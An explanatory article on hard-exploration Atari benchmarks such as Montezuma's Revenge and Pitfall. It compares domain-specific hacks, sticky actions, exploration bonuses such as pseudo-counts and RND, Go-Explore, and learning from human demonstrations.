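# When benchmark breakthroughs rely on domain-specific hacks: hard-exploration Atari games and later AI evaluations

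## Atari games as a test of general learning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. They care about the score mainly for what it suggests about other tasks. But a score can rise either because the system has become better at learning in general or because its builders added a domain-specific hack, which is help that works only on that benchmark or a narrow family of similar tasks. The score alone does not show which happened. One of the best documented arguments about how to tell the difference concerns two Atari video games of the 1980s, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

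Pitfall shows how much a score can depend on code written for a particular game. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) tested two versions of a search program of the same name on Pitfall. For one version, they wrote code that read the character's position off the screen and tracked which room the character was in. The resulting players averaged 59,494 points, more than human experts score. The other version used a shrunken grey copy of the screen and no code written for Pitfall. It reached about 22 rooms and never found any points. Whether the large score counts as progress depends on what the game was supposed to measure when Atari became a benchmark.

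### Reinforcement learning and the Arcade Learning Environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) defines the standard terms. The program, called the agent, acts on an environment. After each action, it receives the environment's current configuration, called the state, and a number called the reward, which indicates how good its actions have been. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, or gives a probability to each action. The agent tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Designers express the goal through the reward. In Sasikumar's example of a racing game, a small penalty at every time step makes finishing quickly the best policy.

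An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never discover a better one, so it must sometimes try other actions to learn what they do. This is called exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means using what the agent already knows. Deciding how and how much to explore is one of the oldest problems in the field, and it is what makes Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall hard.

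Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, turned the Atari 2600 home console into a test bed for AI agents. Their software runs the original games in an emulator, sends the agent the screen image and the change in score, and accepts joystick moves. They wanted to measure general competence, meaning the ability to handle many different tasks without being tailored to any of them. So they adjusted their learning programs on only five games and tested them on 50 others.

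Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* why old video games suited this purpose. The games differ enough to demand different skills, and people find them challenging. They were also made by commercial designers with no stake in any learning algorithm, so no experimenter could have shaped the tasks, even unconsciously, to suit a favourite method. The collection had to be broad because a programmer can write a decent player for any single Atari game by hand, which would teach us little about machine learning.

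The deep Q-network, or DQN, made the benchmark famous. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven games with the same network design and settings. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Earlier systems had mostly relied on features, which are descriptions of the screen that people designed in advance. DQN received the pixels, the score, the list of possible actions and a signal that the game had ended. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still treats learning to choose joystick actions from raw pixels as a major achievement.

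DQN works by estimating, for each possible action, how much reward will follow if the agent takes it. Later rewards count for slightly less than early ones. A neural network produces these estimates, called Q-values, from the last four screen images. After a move, the program compares the estimate it made with a better informed target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value on the next screen)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor for future rewards, typically 0.99. The program then adjusts the network's weights to bring the old estimate closer to the target. It trains on random samples of stored past play, because consecutive screens are too similar to make good training data. DQN explores by acting at random some of the time. In the 2013 experiments, every action was random at the start, and the random share fell to one in ten over the first million frames.

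### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

Random actions are good enough for a game like Breakout, where a flailing paddle soon hits the ball and scores. They are close to useless in Montezuma's Revenge. The player guides a small figure through a labyrinth of rooms, 24 to a level, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding monsters. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, describe what the first reward takes. The figure has to

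1. climb down two ladders,
2. walk across the screen and over a suspended platform,
3. jump over a monster,
4. climb another ladder to a key.

The score doesn't change until the figure touches the key. The figure must then return almost to where it started, where the key can open either of two doors. Opening one uses up the key, so each further door needs another key.

DQN chooses among 18 joystick and button combinations every four frames. If an agent choosing at random had to get just ten of these choices exactly right, it would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts (18 to the tenth power). Several actions often have the same effect, which improves the odds, but the real route takes far more than ten choices. A person new to the game has better odds because, as Hosu and Rebedea point out, human players already know that only up and down are worth trying on a ladder, and they recognise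 keys and doors.

Researchers call a game like this a hard-exploration game because random play almost never finds a reward to learn from. As long as r is zero on every frame, DQN's formula sets the target to a discounted copy of the network's own estimate of the next screen's value, so training on it provides no information about the game's goal.

Machado and colleagues trained DQN for 200 million frames, equivalent to about 38 days of continuous play, and its final average score on Montezuma's Revenge was 0.0. Their learning curves show that DQN occasionally earned rewards during training but did not learn to do so consistently. The researchers also tested an older kind of learner that works from a fixed description of the coloured blobs on the screen and their relative positions. It too explored by taking occasional random actions, yet it averaged 574 points, with large differences between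 runs. Part of DQN's trouble was therefore that it had to learn both to interpret the screen and to choose actions from the same few rewards. People designed the blob description by hand, but they used it unchanged on all 60 games in the study, so it was not tailored to a single game, unlike code that reads the room number in Pitfall.

Pitfall is harder than Montezuma's Revenge because its rewards are deceptive as well as sparse. Sparse rewards come only after long and exact sequences of actions, while deceptive ones lead the learner away from the goal. Pitfall's player runs through a jungle of 255 rooms with only 32 positive rewards, by Ecoffet and colleagues' count, and many ordinary actions lose a few points. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the difference between sparse and deceptive rewards with a robot that searches a disaster area. Survivors are few, so rewards for finding them are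 sparse. If the designers add a sensible-looking penalty for damage, the robot will probably get hurt many times before it finds anybody, and it may learn to stay put.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe Pitfall agents that learned to stand completely still or shuffle back and forth near the start. Given the rewards these agents had encountered, this made sense, because zero is better than a negative score. In tests by Machado and colleagues, DQN did worse than zero, scoring −21.4. Apart from its rewards, Pitfall is also difficult because many of its rooms look almost identical but require different actions, so an agent that sees only the current screen often cannot tell where it is.

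More computation did not help much. Ecoffet and colleagues surveyed standard reinforcement learning methods trained on up to 22 billion frames and found that none scored above 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge or above zero on Pitfall. DeepMind (2020), which built DQN, still listed both games, along with Solaris and Skiing, as four Atari games on which deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed to score.

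### Memorised button presses

A program can get a high score on an Atari game without using the images on the screen. The console had no source of randomness, and the 2013 emulator started each game from the same state, so the same sequence of button presses always produced exactly the same game. A program could therefore search for one good sequence, store it and replay it. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues noted a similar problem with an earlier method that evolved neural networks on these repeatable games and ended up exploiting design flaws in several of them.

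Some of the researchers who built and revised the benchmark wrote a deliberately crude algorithm, called the Brute, to show how far memory alone could go. The Brute identifies each moment of a game by the complete record of everything that has happened since the start, without interpreting the picture, and stores these records as a branching tree. When a game ends, it works backwards along the branch it played and updates the best total score found so far beyond each point. In the next game it follows the best branch, occasionally deviating at random to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try an action only once at a given point to learn its result there. It cannot apply what it found on one branch to a similar situation on another.

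In an early evaluation, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games, an embarrassing result for a benchmark of general competence. Machado and colleagues used a stricter protocol that averages scores during training, and the Brute still beat DQN on two of five games.

The usual remedy at the time was the no-op start, in which the player must do nothing (a "no-op") for a random number of frames, commonly up to 30, before acting. Enemies and hazards are then in slightly different positions, which defeats a single memorised sequence but little else. After the wait the game is still deterministic, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. In some games, such as Freeway, the wait makes no difference.

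They proposed sticky actions instead. At every time step there is a fixed probability, which they set at 25%, that the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action:

executed action = new choice, with probability 0.75
executed action = previous action, with probability 0.25

The effect resembles a player releasing a button slightly late. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay on the next step, but errors accumulate when a recorded sequence of actions is replayed. If the sequence contains twenty changes of button, the chance that all twenty take effect on time is 0.75 to the twentieth power, or about 0.3%.

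Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN on five games with and without the new rule. These are the average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
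| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, the two games where it had been ahead. DQN's largest loss was 11%, also on Asterix, and it scored slightly higher than before on two games. The learner with the blob description lost between 1% and 19%. Five games is a small sample, but the gap is so wide that it seems safe to conclude that a little randomness throughout the game separates a player that reacts to what it sees from one that repeats memorized moves.

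However, most Atari papers after DQN still followed the older rule of testing with no-op starts, so two published scores on the same game may come from tests of quite different difficulty.

### Scores on a human scale

Raw scores mean little across games, since a good result is about 30 points in Freeway and many thousands in Asterix. Researchers therefore convert them to a human-normalised score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the formula that DeepMind used for DQN:

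human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

The normalised score sets random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%. In Bellemare and colleagues' figures for the game H.E.R.O., random play scored 712 points, a human beginner 6,087, and one of their learning programs 6,459. The program's normalised score is therefore 100 × (6,459 − 712) / (6,087 − 712), or about 107%. The same play might have earned a much lower percentage if the reference had been a professional games tester, as it was for DQN.

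By this measure DQN was a clear success. Kumaran and Hassabis report that in the enlarged 2015 study it passed 75% of the professional's level on more than half of 49 games. Such a summary can look excellent even when agents score zero on a few games, as they did for years. This is one reason Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall attracted so much work, including work on giving the agent extra help.

### The kinds of help

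On a strict reading of the benchmark's purpose, the same program plays every game and gets only the screen, the score, the controls and the signal that the game is over. Researchers have added to this setup in five main ways, often combining several.

- Demonstrations are recordings of successful play, usually by a person. Hosu and Rebedea proposed mixing a human player's recorded moves into the memory from which DQN learns, so that the training data would contain rewards from the first day. The agent then no longer has to find the key by luck.

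- State resets restore the emulator to a saved moment, so that the agent need not play its way back there. The Arcade Learning Environment has commands for this built in. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 moments from a human's game and started each training episode from one of them at random, in the hope that some lay close enough to a reward for random moves to reach it. This combines a reset with a demonstration, since a person had done the travelling. They began their test games from the saved moments as well, which makes the resulting scores hard to compare with those of an agent that starts in the first room.

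- Hand-written features tell the agent what matters on the screen. When they encode facts about one particular game, such as the room number in Pitfall, they are a form of domain knowledge. Small facts count too. Some researchers ended each training episode when the agent lost a life, and Machado and colleagues advised against it, partly because the number of lives is information about the specific game.

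- Deterministic training leaves the randomness out while the agent learns and switches it on only for the test. Ecoffet and colleagues, who relied on it, argue that many real applications allow the same thing: engineers usually train a robot in a simulator, they can make the simulator repeat itself exactly, and only the finished policy has to cope with an unpredictable world. Most of the methods they compared themselves with had to handle randomness during training too.

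- Tuning on the test game means choosing a program's settings, such as its learning speed, by looking at results on the very game whose score the researchers will report. The split into five games for tuning and 50 for testing was meant to prevent it. By 2017, Machado and colleagues found, researchers were applying the split inconsistently. Some tuned on the entire collection, and some chose separate settings for each game, which brings back the tailoring that the benchmark was supposed to rule out.

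## Exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge

An exploration bonus needs none of this help. It is an extra reward that the learning program pays itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, on top of whatever the game pays:

training reward = game reward + β × bonus

The number β sets how much novelty counts relative to points. The bonus formula is the same for every game and contains nothing about ladders, keys or skulls, so researchers could reasonably hope that a bonus that worked on Montezuma's Revenge would also work elsewhere.

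### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

The simplest bonus depends on how many times the program has visited a state. The Nth visit gives a bonus of 1/√N, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. In problems with few states, mathematicians can prove a limit on how far an agent with this kind of bonus will fall short of the best policy.

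Counting visits to each exact screen doesn't work in Atari games, because a screen is new if a skull moves by one pixel. Nearly every count stays at zero, so all screens look equally novel. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan et al., 2016) replaced these counts with a pseudo-count, which also rises when the agent visits similar screens.

They start from a density model, a program that assigns each possible screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Let p be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and p′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, with N sightings of this screen among n screens in total, the two numbers would be

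p = N / n and p′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = p × (1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Suppose the model assigns a state a probability p of 0.02. If seeing the state once more raises p to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is about 2. If p rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because such a small change means the model has already been trained on plenty of relevant experience.

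The density model in the 2016 experiments, CTS, was simple. It shrank each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels, predicted each pixel from a few of its neighbours, and multiplied the probabilities. The researchers checked the resulting pseudo-counts on Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings, though it remained a fraction of that number.

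The bonus itself was

bonus = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

A new screen therefore gives a bonus of 0.5, a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 gives about 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 gives 0.005.

After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with two for an agent without it. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. The agent observed only the screen. The researchers read its room number from the console's memory only to draw their maps.

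Besides adding the bonus, Bellemare and colleagues changed DQN's training target to include the total reward the agent actually went on to collect, so that a rare reward would affect the value estimates for earlier states sooner. Without this change, the agent with the bonus still explored far more than the agent without it, but its performance soon deteriorated.

The first paper to make real progress on Montezuma's Revenge also reported results on 60 games for a second learning algorithm, A3C, and these suggested that the bonus helped unevenly. With the bonus, the number of games on which A3C failed to clearly beat random play fell from 15 to 10. The average score rose from 121 to 7,956 on Zaxxon, but it fell from 34,363 to 8,706 on Up and Down and from −9 to −156 on Pitfall. When the test used sticky actions, A3C had the best score on 26 games without the bonus and on 24 with it.

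### Random Network Distillation

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) asked whether a better density model would produce better exploration. But according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the papers that followed the 2016 result on Montezuma's Revenge matched it without exceeding it. The 2018 paper's method, RND, needs no density model. A neural network makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so RND uses the size of those errors to measure novelty.

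What should the network predict? An obvious choice is the next screen, but this runs into what researchers call the noisy-TV problem. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors will be drawn to anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static, and will never tire of it. RND avoids this by setting a prediction problem whose answer depends only on the current screen and involves no chance:

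1. The program creates a target network with random weights and never trains it. Given a screen, this network outputs a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screen always produces the same list.
2. It creates a second network, the predictor, which also takes a screen and outputs a list of the same length.
3. As the agent plays, the program feeds each new screen to both networks. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs.
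4. The program divides the bonus by a running estimate of its typical spread, since raw errors vary greatly between games and over time.
5. It trains the agent on the game reward and the bonus, and trains the predictor to match the target on the screens just visited. The error on those screens falls, so they pay less next time.

Burda and colleagues also count the agent's expected game reward only up to "game over", but count its expected exploration bonuses into the next game. They give the example of a player called Alice, who tries a risky jump to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If her expected bonuses ended with the game, she would be too cautious to try. The agent estimates the future value of each kind of reward separately and adds the two estimates.

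The sticky actions used in these experiments created their own noisy-TV problem. A comparison agent earned its bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, and on Montezuma's Revenge it ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether the game would repeat its last move and carry it across, so the error never went away. That agent averaged 400 points. RND averaged 8,152 after about two billion frames, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a bonus. The average human score in this comparison is 4,753, and Burda and colleagues described RND as the first method to exceed it without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

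RND rarely finished the first level. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and passed the level once, for a best score of 17,500. The average across runs was 7,570. With 1,024 parallel copies of the game, the average reached 10,070. Ecoffet and colleagues put RND's success rate at 10% of runs.

Burda and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of keys. The level has four keys and six doors, and the last room is behind two of the doors. To reach it, the agent has to save keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The exploration bonus for trying this was too small to outweigh those points, so the agent managed it only by accident. RND handles what the researchers call local exploration well, such as finding out what happens when the agent touches an object, but it does not handle plans that span a whole level well.

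RND has other weaknesses. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that it depends on suitable random starting weights and that its bonus fades as the predictor learns to match the target everywhere. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) was still addressing RND's erratic bonuses.

RND's results were also mixed outside Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues compared variants of RND in detail on that game, then tested the method on five other hard-exploration games. RND clearly beat PPO without a bonus on Venture (1,859 to 0) and Private Eye (8,666 to 105), made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and found no positive reward on Pitfall.

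### The same bonuses across 60 games

By 2019 it was hard to tell how much of the progress was due to the bonuses. The 2016 agent trained for 100 million frames and RND for 1.97 billion, and the two used different learning algorithms. Smaller details also affected scores. In the 2016 experiments, A3C with the bonus averaged 1,127 points on Montezuma's Revenge if an episode lasted until the game was over, but only 143 if it ended whenever the agent lost a life.

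In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues therefore varied only the exploration method. Bellemare, who had led the pseudo-count work, was a coauthor. The group published the full results in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021).

Every agent used Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, and trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The researchers compared averages over five runs. The baseline explored with DQN's ε-greedy rule, which occasionally takes a random action. The researchers tested it against RND, pseudo-counts with two different density models, and ICM, a bonus that rewards the agent for errors in predicting the effects of its own actions. They also included Noisy Networks, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights instead of using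 a bonus.

These are some of the average scores at the end of training. The first seven games are the ones the 2016 study classified as hard to explore with sparse rewards; the last three are easier or have denser rewards.

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | RND | Noisy Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
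| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 18,773 | 42,993 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 9,719 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, both bonuses raised the score more than sixfold with the same learner and the same amount of play, but RND scored only slightly higher than the pseudo-counts from 2016. On the other six hard-exploration games, neither bonus gave a clear advantage over occasional random actions, and on Gravitar both did worse.

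The results are no better across the full collection of 60 games. RND scored higher than ε-greedy on 25 games and lower on 34, and pseudo-counts with CTS scored higher on 18 and lower on 41. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise, but a generally useful exploration method should not score lower this often. Noisy Networks scored higher than ε-greedy on 44 games, despite doing only half as well as the best bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga and colleagues found that methods that did better on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse across the whole collection.

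Some of RND's earlier successes seem to have depended on the learner it was paired with. Without a bonus, PPO scored nothing on Venture, but Rainbow scored 1,592. On Private Eye, Rainbow without a bonus scored three times as much as PPO with RND. Taïga and colleagues suggest that one of Rainbow's components, prioritised replay, has some of the same effect as a bonus. It trains the learner more often on stored experiences it had predicted badly, so a single lucky reward can have a large effect. This may matter even on Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues note that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, so much of the difficulty lies in learning from such a rare event.

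When the researchers extended the runs to a billion frames, agents trained with exploration bonuses levelled off or got worse on most of the hard-exploration games, and only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge. However, the researchers had chosen the settings for runs of 200 million frames, and they acknowledge that settings chosen for the longer runs would probably have done better.

### Fitting a method to one game without writing code for it

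These bonuses suit Montezuma's Revenge much better than other games, even though nothing about the game was written into them. The choice of settings may be one reason. Exploration researchers commonly tuned their methods on Montezuma's Revenge and then reported results on other hard games with the same settings. Taïga and colleagues did the same in their main comparison. For the pseudo-counts with a neural density model, they tried five values for each of two settings and kept the ones that worked best on Montezuma's Revenge. Tuning this way could easily favour a large bonus that distracts the agent in games where exploration is easy.

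To check, they retuned CTS and RND on five different games (Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout). Scores improved on these games. On Seaquest, for example, the advantage of CTS over ε-greedy grew from 120% to 140%. But scores did not improve on easy games outside that set, and both methods still did far better than ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge. The settings were therefore not the main cause.

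The design of methods can also become fitted to one game. Research groups try many ideas, and an idea that raises the score on a famous game is more likely to be published, copied and improved. If the field nearly always uses the same game, the surviving designs will tend to suit it, even if no researcher writes game-specific code. The field as a whole is then tuning on the test game, only more slowly. A separate set of test games does little to prevent this if researchers pay most attention to a single game's score.

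The experiment can't show how much of this selection took place, because it includes only methods that survived. A more innocent explanation is that Montezuma's Revenge may be one of the few hard games where exploration is still the main obstacle. The 2016 study classified games as hard because DQN with random actions failed on them, and stronger learners have since made progress on several without any bonus. Under either explanation, a high score on Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence that a method will help on another game.

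The comparison may also understate RND's performance. Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus formula and left out the other techniques from the original paper, including the separate value estimates, which helps explain why their version scored 5,199 instead of 8,152. They expected the same techniques might also help the other bonuses. Their results are therefore better evidence about the bonuses themselves than about the best complete agent one could build around each.

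Later agents, such as DeepMind's Never Give Up, still used bonuses, and some later studies chose their games more carefully. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this comparison as its reason for testing on three hard-exploration games and three easy ones, none of which is Montezuma's Revenge.

### Detachment and derailment

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues, who developed Go-Explore, the search program from the Pitfall example, criticized bonuses for a different reason. They proposed that bonus-driven agents fail largely because they don't reliably return to the promising places they have found, and they split this failure into two problems.

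Detachment means losing track of a place from which there was more to explore. For example, an agent might start each game between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, collecting bonuses as it goes, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. Plenty of bonuses remain in the unexplored half of the west maze, but the agent has already used up the ones along the path there. It has probably also forgotten the way, because its network has since trained for a long time on the east maze.

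An obvious fix is to let the bonus grow back. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes an agent from 1990, Dyna-Q+, whose bonus for a state grew the longer the agent went without visiting it. Ecoffet and colleagues object that an agent with a renewed bonus could repeat the same fruitless cycle. They say that storing all past play might prevent the forgetting, but that the store would have to be very large, which makes training unstable in other ways.

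Derailment means failing on the way back to a place the agent is still trying to reach. Agents with bonuses usually also take some random actions to find new states, and these actions interfere with the return journey. Taïga and colleagues' ε-greedy agents acted at random 1% of the time after the early part of training. If a route required 300 exact choices in a row, such an agent would complete it without a random action only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Most routes leave some room for error, but the problem grows with distance, and the most interesting places are often the furthest away.

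Ecoffet and colleagues presented this diagnosis as a hypothesis. They tested it more directly in *First return, then explore* (2020), using a simulated robot arm that received a reward only when it put an object on a particular shelf. They compared Go-Explore with a PPO agent that received a count-based bonus. Both used the same coarse description of the situation, including where the gripper was and whether it was holding the object. Go-Explore reliably found solutions within 20 million frames, while the PPO agent found no reward in any of its 40 runs of two billion frames each. The PPO agent received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which the researchers attribute to derailment.

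This is good evidence that returning to promising states matters, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Go-Explore restored saved simulator states in this experiment, so it could not forget how to return to them or fail on the way. The researchers also built a version that uses a trained network to travel back. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, so restoring states cannot fully explain Go-Explore's results. However, that version used hand-written code to identify its room and the keys it held, so its score is not directly comparable with RND's.

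*First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested one part of the idea more cleanly. It compared agents that set their own goals, varying only whether they continued to explore after reaching a goal. Those that kept exploring reached a wider variety of states and performed better, both in small grid worlds and in simulated movement tasks. This supports exploring from the far end of a known route, but the study did not measure how often bonus-driven agents lose their way on Montezuma's Revenge.

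Detachment and derailment do not explain every failure on Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues attribute the agent's trouble with the last two doors to its spending keys too early on nearer doors, which give an immediate reward. In their explanation, the agent can easily return to promising places, so an agent with a perfect memory for routes could make the same mistake.

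## Learning from a human demonstration

In Montezuma's Revenge, a recording of a good human game shows an agent the route to the first key and the order in which to open the doors, so the agent does not have to find them by chance. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used such recordings to train agents that scored far higher than any agent trained with an exploration bonus had. Their methods used different information from the recordings, so the agents had different amounts left to learn.

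### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, needed only one recorded game. Their method, which other researchers call the backward algorithm, doesn't train the agent to copy the player. It uses the recording mainly as a supply of places to start:

1. A person plays the game once, and the program saves the emulator's state at each step, along with the actions and rewards.
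2. The program restores a state near the end of the recording, and the agent plays on from there. An ordinary learning algorithm (PPO, which RND also used) trains it to raise the game score.
3. The program checks how often the agent scores at least as much as the person did on the same stretch of the game. Once the agent manages this in 20% of its attempts, the program moves the starting point slightly earlier.
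4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the starting point reaches the beginning of the game. The agent then plays the whole game without the recording.

In the first room, for example, the agent begins right in front of the key and needs a single jump to reach it. Later it begins halfway up the ladder to the key, then just before the skull, then on the rope, and finally where a normal game begins. At each stage it has only a little to discover, because it can already play the part that follows.

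### The arithmetic of starting near the end

Salimans and Chen write the chance of reaching the key by random play as a product of five sub-steps:

P(key) = P(down ladder 1) × P(down rope) × P(down ladder 2) × P(jump over skull) × P(up ladder 3)

Suppose each sub-step has a 0.1 chance of success. A random player starting from the top gets all five right with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 tries on average. With saved states, the agent first practises only the last ladder, which takes about 10 tries. It then starts before the skull, needs about 10 more tries to make the jump, and climbs the ladder as it has already learned to do. Learning all five sub-steps this way takes about 50 tries.

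This sum depends on some generous assumptions: the sub-steps are independent, a failure ends the try, and every saved state lies on a route that works. The most important assumption is that the agent learns a sub-step from one success and never fails at it again. If the agent instead performs each learned sub-step correctly 90% of the time, the total rises only from 50 tries to about 62. But a neural network needs many successes to learn anything, and the real agent trained for about 50 billion frames, so the example is useless for forecasting training time. It does show that the method helps because the difficulties of the sub-steps add up instead of multiplying.

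Salimans and Chen confirmed this in a toy problem, a walk along a cliff with N positions. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the edge, and the only reward is at the far end. Starting from the beginning, the agent needs on the order of 2ᴺ random steps to find the reward. Starting from demonstration states, the training time grew with N². For 20 positions, that is about 400 instead of about a million, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), describes the growth as linear. The two figures may measure different things, since the number of attempts grows in proportion to N but each attempt also gets longer as the start moves back.

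### What the score of 74,500 measured

The recorded game scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. Salimans and Chen were novices who reached this score with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. Expert players report scores more than ten times as high without such a tool.

The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes, the highest published result at the time. Much of its game mirrored the recording, but it picked up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after enough time, which Salimans and Chen had not known. The agent could not have replayed the recording exactly, because it chose actions at different intervals from the human player and its choices were slightly random. It therefore rarely reached exactly the states in the recording and had to cope with similar ones.

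When games began with up to 30 frames of no-ops, the agent still matched the demonstration's score in most of them. Its average score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions and to 8,400 when it took a random action 1% of the time. Salimans and Chen say, based on anecdotal evidence, that such disturbances also hurt human players, but less.

The demonstration looks much less valuable when the agents are tested with sticky actions. RND reached about the same average in that test without a demonstration, when it trained on as many parallel copies of the game as the backward algorithm used. The comparison is slightly unfair to Salimans and Chen, because RND had trained with sticky actions and their agent encountered them only in the test. To address this weakness, Go-Explore later used the backward algorithm in a phase called robustification, which trains a network to repeat a solution when the game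 is unpredictable.

The method was also fragile. Salimans and Chen could not find settings that worked for the full length of Gravitar or Pitfall. They suspect these games are harder to see, because they struggled to play them from the shrunken screen themselves and larger networks helped somewhat. Even Montezuma's Revenge required careful tuning of how randomly the agent acted, since random actions cause mistakes. If matching the recorded score takes 100 risky moves and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it succeeds in only 13% of attempts. That is below the 20% threshold, so the starting point stops moving. But if the agent hardly ever acts randomly, it stops discovering better moves.

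OpenAI acknowledged in the blog post that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed. Each run took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how often runs failed.

### Saved states without the ordering

Human checkpoint replay, a 2016 method by Hosu and Rebedea, also let the agent start in distant parts of the game, but it used its saved moments in random order. The agent averaged 379 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 177 for random play from human starting points. It learned to collect rewards close to where it started, including the first key, but it didn't learn to avoid monsters. Most of the saved moments had no reward nearby, so the agent usually still faced the original problem of finding a distant reward.

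The order of the starting points therefore seems to matter at least as much as the saved states. Salimans and Chen found it essential to move the starting point gradually from the end of the demonstration to the beginning. They also tried a fixed schedule, but found that on a game this difficult the timing had to depend on the agent's success. However, their agent had a larger network than the 2016 agent and trained on far more than its 50 million frames, so the gap between scores of 379 and 74,500 reflects much more than the order of the starting points.

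### Recorded moves as training data

A demonstration can also help an agent that always starts at the beginning of the game. Hosu and Rebedea mixed about five and a half hours of human play into DQN's training data, but this raised the score only to 218. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) achieved a much higher score with less human play in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. Their agent, DQfD, received three to twelve recorded games for each Atari title, including the screens, the player's actions and the rewards.

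DQfD trains on the recordings before it plays at all. Ordinary DQN training would go wrong at this stage. A recording shows what happened after the action the person took, but contains nothing about most of the other 17. The network's estimates for those are arbitrary, and DQN's target uses the highest estimate, so a groundless high number would spread to earlier states. Hester and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the human's action above the rest:

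penalty = highest value of (Q(action) + margin) − Q(human's action)

The margin is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for every other action. If the network's estimate is 2.0 for the human's jump and 1.5 for a step to the left, adding the margin raises the step to 2.3, and the penalty is the difference of 0.3. Training reduces the penalty by raising the estimate for the jump or lowering the one for the step. After this stage the agent plays on its own, but the recordings stay in its training data permanently.

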